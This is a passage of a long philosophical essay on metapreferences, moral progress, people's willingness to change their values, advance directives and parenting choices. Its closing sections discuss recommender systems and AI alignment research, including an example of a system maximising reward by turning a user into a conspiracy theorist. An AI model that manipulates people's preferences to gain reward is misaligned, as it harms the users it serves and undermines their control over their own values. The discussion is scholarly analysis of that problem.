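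The main problem with the standard is that nobody can compare past values with the moral truth directly. We can compare them only with our current beliefs about it, and the random-walk argument applies to those beliefs too. Buchanan and Powell (2018) argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that, given how often people have been wrong about morality, even a realist would be rash to define progress as better compliance with the norms we now accept.

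Measuring progress towards an ideal society doesn't avoid the problem either. Following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, Buchanan and Powell argue that an ideal close to the present is likely to share the present's blind spots. Someone in a slave society might have imagined an ideal in which every slaveholder was kind. If the ideal is very different from the present, we know too little about what living there would be like to be confident that it is ideal.

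### Endorsement by the earlier or the later self

An anti-realist can instead say that values improve when the people whose values change endorse the change. The anti-realist must then say whether that endorsement has to come before or after the change.

If later endorsement is enough to make a change in values an improvement, abolition passes, since almost everyone now approves of it. But brainwashing can pass too, and so can random drift, since every generation could approve of its own values. Endorsement beforehand is a harder test. Many slaveholders would have rejected the values of the people who came after them. Others, like Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal, already held principles that counted against slavery. Enslaved people were also members of the earlier society, and most of them didn't need new values to want slavery to end. So whether that society would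 have endorsed abolition depends on whose endorsement counts, which the test doesn't specify.

Sauer relies on a connection between earlier and later values to answer the charge that believers in progress are merely congratulating themselves. He imagines a society of chess players. If they woke up one day as poker players for no reason, it would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior. But suppose instead that chess suits some of them badly, so those players protest and ask for a few rules more like poker's. The new rules suit more people, so the society adopts more of them, and neighbouring societies begin to copy it. Sauer thinks moral change has been a similar learning process, in which later values grew out of problems with earlier ones.

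Having reasons for the changes matters, but a series of changes can go badly wrong even if the person accepts every step, as happens with the Gandhi who keeps taking pills. Requiring both the first and the last self to endorse the whole change would rule this out, since the original Gandhi would never agree to become a killer. But then a committed slaveholder who came to see that he was wrong would not count as having improved, because his earlier self would have hated the person he became.

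Sauer also points out that we judge past science and mathematics by present standards, and nobody calls that smug. But an ancient astronomer could have checked for himself that present astronomy predicts eclipses better than his own did. A slaveholder had no comparable test to show him that abolitionist values were better, so the comparison helps Sauer less than it seems to.

### The quality of the process

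The remaining standard is how a change came about. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines an ambitious version, which it calls pure proceduralism. The idea draws on Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedural justice. A perfect procedure always gives a just result, and an imperfect one gives a just result more or less often. In both cases, there is a separate test of whether the result is just. In pure procedural justice there is no separate test, and the result is just because people followed the right procedure, as in a fair lottery. Similarly, a pure proceduralist about progress thinks that any change produced by the right kind of process is progressive.

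The paper's test case is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's "democratic contractualism", on which moral inquiry should resemble an ideal conversation. Everyone who might be affected takes part, they are as well informed as possible, and they treat each other with sympathy and as equals. The conversation has several stages:

- Someone describes a situation from which she wants relief.
- The others decide whether it is an urgent problem.
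- They suggest and try out ways of dealing with it.
- They stop when they reach a response that everyone affected would endorse.

On Kitcher's view, a change is progress if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations. He takes moral truths to be the judgements that would remain stable as people followed this method, so progress doesn't require a moral truth that was already there to discover.

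Kitcher treats the movements to abolish slavery as model cases of progress. Enslaved people wanted relief, and a conversation that included them as equals would hardly have endorsed their enslavement. However, the requirement to treat everyone as an equal rules out most of what slaveholders believed, so a slaveholder could reject the procedure for the same reasons that he rejected abolition. Kitcher hopes to discover the right procedure by studying clear cases of progress. But people choose those cases by their present values, so they may admire a procedure only because it produced people like them.

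*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises two other problems. One is what Kitcher calls false consciousness, in which people accept unfair limits on their own lives. If women in a patriarchal society never complain, nobody will raise their situation in the conversation. Kitcher says that societies should review such limits from time to time even when nobody objects. The paper replies that a pure proceduralist can't justify this duty, because before the conversation she has no standard by which the women's acceptance is a mistake. It suggests that she might give up the duty, since people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by being told. That answer seems inadequate in Ruth's case, because no pig will ever raise its own situation, and so pigs depend on someone like her to do it for them.

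The other problem is explaining why progress matters, and why abolition was moral progress when alphabetising a bookshelf isn't. According to Kitcher, people invented morality because their limited concern for one another kept causing trouble. If the ideal conversation is valuable only because it saves people trouble, that explains why abolition was useful but not why it was morally good. Explaining why it was good seems to require a standard from outside the procedure, which a pure proceduralist can't use. The paper leaves open whether a better version of the view could succeed.

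### Treating a good process as evidence

On a more modest view, a good process is evidence that values have improved but isn't what makes them better. Buchanan and Powell argue that judgements about progress are more reliable when people know the relevant facts, hear points of view that others might exclude, and know how their norms have changed before. Extreme inequality makes such judgements less reliable. Their example is a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from a French aristocrat to her daughter. She comes across as a loving grandmother, then casually approves of the torture and hanging of villagers who had protested against a tax.

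Inequality can also make false beliefs look true. If a society keeps a group from learning and gives its members only menial work, everyone else will see few signs of their ability and take this as proof that they have none. Slaveholders formed their opinions in these conditions, so their confidence that slavery was acceptable was poor evidence that it was. This partly answers the random-walk argument, because it gives us a reason to discount their values besides how much they differ from ours. Slaveholders could have understood this reason, since they would have expected a judge in a land dispute to hear both sides.

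This view doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. A realist can say that better conditions help people find moral truths, and an anti-realist can say that those conditions help people find out what they would endorse if better informed. But a good process is only evidence that the new values are better, and doesn't explain what makes them better. This evidence can also mislead in individual cases, because people sometimes reason carefully and reach a terrible conclusion. Conversely, Wilfred Owen's values may have improved in the trenches, where conditions for moral reflection were poor.

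Buchanan and Powell allow for more than one answer to what makes values better. On their pluralist account, moral progress includes better compliance with valid norms and improvements in people's motives and virtues, none of which reduces to the others. Their list is provisional because people may find that some items don't belong or that others are missing. Critics could object that the account isn't very informative because it doesn't explain what the items have in common. Buchanan and Powell reply that nobody has shown that morality has a single basis, so we shouldn't assume that moral progress does.

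They add that the way people achieve progress can itself improve. They contrast the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which they say happened without bloodshed, with abolition in the United States, which took a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. The contrast is too simple, since colonial authorities killed hundreds of people while suppressing a revolt by enslaved Jamaicans shortly before Parliament acted. But the general point is sound. It would be progress if societies improved their values peacefully more often, and people might eventually refuse to call a change progress if it had involved great and avoidable harm.

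### Progress without moral facts

Sauer thinks that "moral progress" simply means that things get morally better, and that we can explain why they do without supposing that there are mind-independent moral facts. In his view, people are more likely to join, copy or stay in societies that make them better off, treat them more equally and give them more freedom. He concludes that such societies tend to win out, so social change is biased towards improvement and values don't drift at random.

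This kind of selection can be very slow, particularly when the people who suffer most can't leave. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. Sauer accepts that for most of history there was little or no progress, and he suggests that progress comes in bursts, as economic growth does. His account assumes that well-being, equality and freedom are what make a society better. An aristocrat who valued honour and rank above all three could accept everything Sauer says about the causes of change and still call the result a decline.

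Sauer would answer that people disagree about basic values much less than they seem to. He cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. In 99.9 per cent of cases, the records described the cooperation as morally good. He also cites Shalom Schwartz's survey of 25,863 adults in 44 countries, which found that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values, including benevolence, security and tradition, but weight them differently.

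Sauer uses these findings against realism. Realists often say that moral facts best explain why societies come to share values. He replies that societies haven't converged, because they agreed about the basic values from the start. But the agreement he describes is very general. Slaveholders valued fairness and loyalty too, and many saw no conflict between these values and owning people. Sauer could say they were wrong about the facts, such as what Africans were capable of. That explains some of their disagreement with abolitionists, but people can agree on all the facts and still differ about whose interests count and how much.

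### Agreement now and agreement after reflection

If everyone would reach the same values after enough reflection, even an anti-realist could have a shared standard of progress. Values would improve as they came closer to those that people would all eventually accept. The research organisation Forethought doubts that present agreement is good evidence for this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons:

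- People with very different aims all want health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter can both support building hospitals. They may disagree much more once they can pursue their ultimate aims directly.
- People often agree because they are under pressure to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.
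- People haven't reflected very much yet. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.
- People may agree on the most urgent improvements, such as curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty, and disagree about what to do after that.

Forethought is also cautious about drawing hope from past progress. Modern values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that traded with each other had reasons to conform. Neither cause would necessarily favour good values in future. Even a reliable cause of progress might not help every group. Groups that suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter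 about 200 million of them a day.

Sauer and Forethought can both be right about how much people agree. Sauer argues that differences in emphasis don't count as fundamental disagreement, which may be enough to answer the realist. But Forethought is asking whether people would choose the same future, and that depends heavily on emphasis. Ruth and Tom share most of their concerns but disagree about pork because they weigh those concerns differently.

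Realism would make agreement more likely, but Forethought thinks people still might not act on the truth. They might find the correct moral view so strange that they would accept it without caring about it, or avoid learning it in case they began to care. Agreement is less likely if anti-realism is true, because Gloor thinks people would then have to choose their own strategies for reflection. Ruth and Tom would probably choose different ones, and could end up disagreeing more than they did at dinner.

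## Good and bad metapreferences in a person

Ruth and Tom may never agree on what would make their values better, but they could agree that some metapreferences would probably harm anyone. A person who never wants to change her mind will keep all her mistakes, whichever standard of improvement is right. We can call a metapreference good if it tends to improve a person's values, and bad if it tends to make them worse or stop them from improving. The same metapreference can be good for one person and bad for another, because its effects depend on the person's starting values and the people around her.

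### How a metapreference affects later values

A metapreference can affect which arguments people hear, because it influences what they read and whom they live among. Tom wants to be faithful to his intuitions, so he has little reason to read about pigs, and he is happiest eating with people who like pork. Ruth joins a group that campaigns for animals. After five years, each has heard hundreds of arguments, nearly all for their own side, although neither has refused to listen to anyone.

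Metapreferences also affect how much weight a person gives an argument. If Ruth, Tom and Mei read the same article about pain in fish, Ruth asks whether her principle covers fish, Tom asks whether he feels anything for them, and Mei calls her friend the vet.

People make commitments partly to influence what they will value later. Ruth might promise the farm animal charity a monthly gift, take a job there or marry a vegetarian. Each would change what she sees every day and make it harder for her to change her mind. Parfit's nobleman used a commitment to control what his later self could do, but a commitment can also preserve the values themselves. For example, a woman who has told all her friends she will never eat meat again would be embarrassed to reconsider.

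Finally, people use their metapreferences to decide whether to keep them. If someone asks Tom whether he should trust his intuitions so much, he will probably consult an intuition. Mei will keep wanting to agree with the people she trusts as long as they think she should. This doesn't show that Tom and Mei are wrong, since everyone has to judge from some standpoint, but if they are wrong, they will find it hard to notice. In the discussion after Steiner's talk, Ben Pace said that people who try to become a different sort of person only sometimes spot the unwanted effects in time to correct them. He had no good theory of how to spot them.

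### Four metapreferences that are probably bad

Wanting to reject every objection to one's values protects the bad values as well as the good ones. The policy obviously appeals to someone who has met a skilled persuader, and it would do little harm to a person whose values were already excellent. But people can't use it to find out whether their values are excellent, and a slaveholder would feel as sure of his values as that person would.

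Most people acquire their first decent values by wanting whatever their group wants, and this works fairly well for a child in a kind family. But the group's values may be bad, or may change for reasons unrelated to whether the change is good. Suppose each of a hundred villagers wants whatever the others want. If they all shun a family because of its religion, each sees ninety-nine neighbours who seem to think this is right. The prejudice could last for generations even if none of them would have thought of it alone.

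Someone who wants to accept every clever argument will have whatever values the last clever person she spoke to argued for. She will also find it hard to do anything that takes years, such as raising a child by consistent principles, because she is likely to hear a clever argument against it before she has finished.

Wanting only what is easy to get can be sensible in small matters. A man of sixty who will never play for his country is better off if he stops longing to. It does more harm when other people or animals depend on the person's concern. Ruth is frustrated because she can do so little for wild animals. She could end her frustration if she stopped caring about them, but just as many would starve. The women in Kitcher's patriarchal society who never complain may have learned to want only what they can get, which makes them more content but leaves the unfair limits in place.

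### An illustration with good and bad arguments

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share p of the arguments a person meets would improve her values by 1 if she accepted them, and that the rest would worsen her values by 1. She has a test for arguments, which might be to wait a week and ask a sensible friend. She accepts 80 per cent of the good arguments and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The average change in her values per argument is then

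0.8p − 0.3(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.3.

The average change would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if she accepted every argument, and 0 if she rejected them all.

| Share of good arguments | With the test | Accepting all | Rejecting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.36 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.69 | +0.80 | 0 |

At p = 0.6, an open person with a fairly good test does better than someone who accepts everything and someone who rejects everything. At p = 0.2, the same person with the same test slowly gets worse, because she meets so many bad arguments that the few she accepts outweigh the good ones. The test does better than rejecting everything only when p is above 3/11 (about 0.27), and better than accepting everything only when p is below 7/9 (about 0.78). So whether openness is good depends on one's surroundings. Elsa, who joined the cult that venerates jazz, would have been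 wise to ignore everything its members told her.

In this example, leaving for better company would have done even more for her values. She gains 0.36 per argument with her imperfect test where p = 0.6, compared with 0.20 if she stays where p = 0.2 and improves her test until it never makes a mistake.

The model leaves out how hard it is to know p. People use the values they already have to estimate how many of the arguments around them are good. A slaveholder living among abolitionists would put p close to 0 and conclude that he should reject everything he heard. The model also assumes a standard for whether values get better or worse, and he and the abolitionists would disagree about that standard.

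The test's success rate may not stay fixed either. Once a persuader knows that Mei always waits a month and asks her old teacher, he can prepare arguments that will still convince her after a month and will also convince the teacher. An argument she has already accepted may also change how she judges the next one, so a single early mistake can lead to many more.

Another simplification is that every argument has an effect of the same size. If each bad argument did three times as much harm, then at p = 0.6 a person with the test would gain only 0.12 per argument, and someone who accepted everything would lose 0.60. It is also unrealistic to assume that someone who rejects every argument stays exactly as she is. Her values can still change because of her friends, her job or her age, and she may not notice the change if she never considers an objection.

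### Why closed minds tend to stay closed

A man who rejects every objection will also reject the objection that doing so is foolish. But a woman who is open to objections has to consider the argument that her openness has done her more harm than good. If she accepts it and becomes closed, she will reject any later argument for opening up again. Like the dogmatist who refuses to open the book, she will no longer consider what could correct her.

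Even if people are rarely argued out of openness, the effect can build up. If a town starts with 1,000 open people, and each year 5 per cent of those still open become closed and never open up again, about 358 will still be open after 20 years and about 77 after 50. If instead 1 per cent of the closed people open up again each year, the share of open people will eventually settle at about one in six.

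A closed metapreference blocks arguments against itself, but some other influences, not necessarily the best ones, can still change the person who holds it. War changed Wilfred Owen. A father who refuses to hear criticism of his politics may lose touch with his daughter and begin to wonder what else he has got wrong. A conformist can change overnight if her group does.

An open person could protect her openness by refusing to consider arguments against it. This would be consistent, because she can want to be open about everything else. But the model gives her a reason not to do this, since in some surroundings she should listen less, and no one could tell her so.

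A person would do better to demand a stronger argument for closing her mind than for an ordinary change, because once her mind is closed she probably won't discover that closing it was a mistake. If she is wrong to stay open, she can still find that out later. She can also close her mind only in part. She might stop listening to one dishonest colleague, or leave one subject alone for a year, and set a date to reconsider.

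The asymmetry explains why closed minds last, but it doesn't prove they are bad. Gandhi would reject any argument for taking the murder pill, including the argument that he should keep an open mind about it, and we should be glad of that.

### A nearby lake and a distant ocean

Steiner compares someone who keeps changing her own preferences to water running downhill. One of his readers explained that the water's position represents her preferences and the slope represents her metapreferences. The water might come to rest in a nearby lake, where Steiner imagines her as still recognisably human, with a few changed preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it might run down to the Mississippi and out to sea, which represents a dull state that keeps very little of what she was like at the start and in which many different people would end up.

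People who prefer to want only what is easy to satisfy can lose what is distinctive about their values. A nurse, a soldier and a composer could each give up their difficult wishes one at a time, until all three wanted much the same comforts. Someone who rejects every objection cannot correct their values, and someone who accepts every clever argument may never settle on any.

But it isn't always good for someone's values to settle close to where they started. A slaveholder who made his values a little more consistent might end up with a neater defence of slavery, and abolition could be a long way from his starting point. Nor is it always bad for many people to end up with the same values, because if moral realism is true, they may all have reached the right ones. Steiner dislikes this shared endpoint, the "ocean", because it loses information about where people's values started, but some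 of that information may be prejudice.

Steiner wasn't sure the metaphor was right. Water moves continuously, but a person can change herself in a single leap, which makes it unclear what counts as near. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a state one leap away might not be so bad, because in one sense it was close. Steiner replied that distance was exactly the problem. The example of Gandhi's pill supports Steiner, because the pill would change Gandhi greatly in one step.

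Steiner also wondered whether a richer description of people could make such leaps look smooth, as in software that gradually turns a picture of one face into another, with every stage in between still a face. This might restore the idea of flow, but it wouldn't show that the flow was safe, since the Gandhi who becomes 5 per cent more murderous with each pill is recognisably a person at every stage.

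### Whether people want to be more moral

Most of this matters only to someone who wants her values to improve, and people seem to give that fairly low priority. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and report how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 informants who knew these people well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin controlled for current trait ratings.

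In one part of the sample in *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020), 48 per cent of people listed becoming less anxious among the three changes they most wanted, and 44 per cent listed becoming less depressed. Only 9 per cent listed becoming more compassionate, and 3 per cent becoming more moral in general.

These percentages measure what people put first, so they don't show that the other 97 per cent had no wish to be more moral. A woman who can't sleep for worry may reasonably want to deal with that before she works on her fairness, and she might treat people better once she has slept. A more troubling finding of Sun and Goodwin's is that, although people generally wanted more of the good traits they thought they lacked, this link was weaker for moral traits. Someone who thought himself rather dishonest was less likely to want to change than someone who thought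 himself rather unproductive.

Leach and Iyer (2023), in a review of research on moral improvement, suggest that people want to see themselves as good and consistent, but wanting to become morally better means accepting a gap between who they are and who they should be. If this is right, some people reject objections to their values because they want to think well of themselves, not because of any view about arguments.

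People who do want to improve may have mixed reasons. For *How and why people want to be more moral*, Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people, in two studies, to describe one change that would make them more moral. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023), participants were more motivated to make a change if they thought it would benefit them, while benefits to others mattered less. Someone who wants to improve for her own benefit may resemble the smoker who wants to lose his taste for cigarettes because of the millionaire's offer. If she wants to be honest only because it is good for business, she may stop wanting it if honesty starts losing her money. The researchers noted that they had asked about changes people would like to make, and that people already trying to change might have different motives.

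### Traits people refuse to enhance

Asking a person whether she would take a drug that alters her character is a more direct test of what she is willing to change. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as feeling comfortable in company, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits, and empathy and kindness as the most. The worry they mentioned most often was that they would no longer be authentic.

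So people seem least willing to change the traits that most affect how they treat others. They may already think they are kind enough, or they may want to be kinder but object to the method, as a smoker may want to quit by his own efforts. The second would be a preference-change preference, which needn't prevent anyone from improving by other means.

Riis and colleagues also showed people advertising slogans. When a slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they fundamentally were, rather than as enhancing them, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental ones. The slogan changed nothing about how the drug worked, so people probably objected to the thought of becoming someone else, not simply to using a drug. If a slogan can remove that objection, it isn't much protection against manipulation, because anyone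 who wants to change a person's values can tell her that she is only becoming her true self.

### Expecting to stay the same

A person who thinks her values have finished changing has little reason to wonder what will change them next. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages make this mistake. They asked 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of Schwartz's ten basic values to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from that same decade of life. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

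They found similar results for personality and for favourite foods, hobbies and friends, in more than 19,000 people altogether. In an experiment with 170 people, one group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier that week. If people do the same with values, they will make commitments too readily, because they expect to keep caring about what they care about now.

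Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone for ten years, so people may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. He also thinks the concert comparison was unfair, because people know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check people's memories against a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, actual change in the survey was 0.52, remembered change was 0.51 and predicted change was 0.65. This suggests that the predictions were less accurate than the memories, but the two studies used different questionnaires, and the check covered only personality.

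David Berreby reports an objection by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. If each of five favourite things has a 30 per cent chance of changing, the best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. So a person can answer "the same" five times and still correctly expect to change. To deal with this kind of problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and again people expected less change than others remembered.

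Later researchers did follow people over time. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of the same American survey, in which 2,390 people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. About 38 per cent predicted the change correctly, 26 per cent expected too much change, and 36 per cent too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people didn't have the illusion.

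Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and found that people underestimated change on average. They argued that average satisfaction can hardly vary even while each person's satisfaction keeps changing. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the direction of change also matters, since younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement. They confirmed that ratings moved by 0.97 points on average when people had predicted 0.82. Both sides can be right, because the average prediction can be too low even though most people don't make that mistake. But a person's satisfaction with her life isn't one of her values, so the dispute settles little about how well people predict changes in their values.

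*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) was smaller but did cover values. It followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they overlooked changes for the worse. In the first group, those whose personality scores fell had predicted a gain of about 4 points out of 100 but lost 12 on average. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13. The pattern for values was similar.

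Molouki and colleagues counted a student as having changed for the "worse" if the student came to care less about a value, because a separate group of people mostly said they would dislike such a change. The ten values included power and pleasure, so even caring less about power would count as a change for the worse. Still, if people seldom foresee changes they would dislike, few will prepare as the nobleman did.

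### Changes of judgement that may be noise

It is also hard to measure how much people really change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people often rate the same moral dilemma differently a week later, and any random part of this variation makes actual change look larger relative to predicted change.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, which repeated some pairs of patients in a different layout. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. In controversial cases like this, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but they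 almost never did so when one patient was clearly the better candidate.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and more often when they found the case harder. Some seemed to change how they decided, taking fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or not paying attention.

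Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones. A person who wants to be moved by good arguments needs to make the same distinction, and she can't make it from her answers alone. Someone who stops considering how many children a patient has may have decided that it shouldn't matter, or may have found a quicker way to finish the survey. If Ruth cares less about wild animals next year, she will have a similar problem. Writing down her reasons now would help her check later whether she had answered them or had only stopped thinking about them.

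## Acting for someone whose preferences can change

Ruth can read her notes next year and decide for herself whether she was right. Other people leave instructions because they expect to lose the ability to decide. Someone else may then have to choose between following those instructions and doing what the person wants now.

### Advance directives

An advance directive is a statement of how a person wants doctors to treat her if she later becomes unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described Margo, who has severe dementia and seems happy. Suppose that years ago she wrote an advance directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She now has such an illness and tells her doctors she wants treatment. On the traditional view in law and medical ethics, they should follow the earlier preference, because she formed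 it when she could still understand and weigh the facts.

Margo may have written her directive because she expected life with dementia to be miserable. If so, her happiness shows that she was wrong, and doctors who let her die would be acting on her mistake. Or she may have wanted her life not to end in dementia, however contented she became. This is partly a metapreference, because she foresaw that she might want to live and didn't want that wish to count. Her happiness doesn't refute this preference, but that doesn't mean her doctors should follow it. A metapreference doesn't automatically override even a preference that the same person has at the same time, and Margo no longer has this one.

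Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 about cases like this. Each participant read about a future version of themselves, their best friend, or a stranger called Robin. The person was healthy at first and had a preference about whether to be treated for a fatal but possibly curable illness if they developed it after a serious mental decline. Participants gave this preference for themselves or their friend, and the researchers assigned Robin's at random. Participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature and read that many years had passed. The person now had Alzheimer's disease and the other illness, and wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before.

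These are the percentages who would follow the later preference:

| Patient | Patient now wants treatment | Patient now refuses treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |

Contrary to the traditional view, most people favoured the later preference in every case, but the majority was much smaller when they were deciding for themselves. Between 51 and 53 per cent thought they would still be their "true self", meaning who they really were deep down, compared with 59 to 75 per cent who thought so about the stranger. In most versions of the story, people who thought the patient was still her true self were more likely to follow her later preference.

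This complicates the common rule that a relative should choose as the patient would have chosen. A daughter who trusts her own sense of what is right may give her mother's present wishes more weight than her mother would have wanted. But the survey doesn't show which of them would be mistaken. Someone deciding for herself still has the earlier preference, so she has the usual reason to protect her present values from a later self, which someone deciding for Robin lacks. The patients were also happy when they wanted treatment and depressed when they refused it, so participants may have been responding to the patients' mood as well as their wishes.

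### "You'll be glad I did it"

Unlike Margo's family, the parents of a baby have no earlier preferences to consult, and their choices will help determine what the child comes to value. Parents often justify such choices by saying that the child will be glad of them later. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that this isn't enough to show that the choices are permissible.

Howard begins with Harman's example of a hearing mother deciding whether her deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. The mother's deaf friends value their community and are glad to be deaf, so she expects to be glad if she refuses the implant. Harman thinks she would be wrong to refuse it on these grounds, partly because Harman believes it is worse to be deaf. Howard doesn't share that belief, and thinks the mother should consider Stevie's later attitude as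 well as her own. But Howard still rejects the mother's argument, because a mother who chose the implant could argue the same way.

Howard's other, more disturbing example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who reported that an old clown from the Fratellini family had said on television that his father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Even if the father had confidently and correctly predicted this gratitude, he still shouldn't have broken the boy's legs.

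According to Howard, the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that the choice being defended would produce. The father should also have asked what his son would think if he grew up with healthy legs. The son would presumably be glad of them and horrified to learn of his father's plan. Stevie, by contrast, might be glad of whichever upbringing he had and accept that the other would also have been reasonable.

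This comparison is an improvement, but it won't settle every case. Suppose a father could raise an injured son so devoted to clowning that the thought of having sound legs horrified him as much as the injury would horrify an uninjured son. The two attitudes would cancel out, but we would still condemn the father for the pain and the injury. Later approval is better evidence when the choice doesn't shape the standard used to judge it. For example, a man who loves parties will probably be glad of a surprise party because it suits tastes he already has.

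### Recommender systems

Computer systems now make many choices that can affect what people want. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, which they often define as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of the field. The approach runs into difficulty when a system changes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

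Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles a website shows each user, are a common example. Designers often train them to maximise engagement, such as clicks. A system can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing her tastes so that she is easier to please or predict. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, claim that we can't tell welcome changes from manipulative ones without knowing what users want their preferences to be.

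Suppose two people who used to watch football videos are shown more and more chess videos over a year, and both come to prefer chess. The first had hoped to find a more demanding hobby, but the second had enjoyed sharing football with her brother and never wanted to lose interest in it. Their recommendations and changes in taste may have been identical, so a complete record of these wouldn't show which person had a complaint. Ashton and Franklin make this kind of argument against technical remedies that ignore metapreferences. One such remedy, by Micah Carroll and others in 2022, penalises a system for shifting users' preferences away from what they would have become under random recommendations. This would discourage the change that the first person welcomed.

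Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask whether she minded. Film ratings already do something similar by warning people what a film contains. The system could also tell a user what it has inferred about her tastes. If it concluded that she loved 1970s musicals, she could reply that this was an accident, or a guilty pleasure she didn't want it to encourage.

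Their argument shows that metapreferences are needed to tell whether a change is welcome, but a welcome change can still involve manipulation. If the system had lied to interest the first person in chess, it would have manipulated her into a hobby she wanted. She might well object to the lies if she knew about them, so any preferences she has about the process matter as well as those about the result. Even these may not be enough, because someone could be too trusting to mind how a system influences her.

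Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could first change a user's metapreferences and then change her other preferences with her full consent. The system could guard against this by recording her metapreferences before it had much influence on her. But that record would be like an advance directive, and after ten years, whether anyone should still follow it might be as unclear as in Margo's case.

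### Eight standards and their costs

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem more exactly. In the usual model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions, the system's actions change the state of the world, and a reward function scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can get different scores depending on which θ we use, and the system's actions can change θ. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

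In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. He would now score each showing at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would score it at 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are three rounds and that leaving him alone scores 0. If we score each round by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories in every round gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. If we score every round by his final preferences, the total is 300, which favors converting him even more. If we use his original preferences, the total is −300, so the system should leave him alone.

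Bob's original preferences give the right answer here, but they would give the wrong one if he had started as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep him one and draw him back if he began to have doubts. An example adapted from Parfit shows a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy every day.

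Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all:

| Standard | What determines the score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
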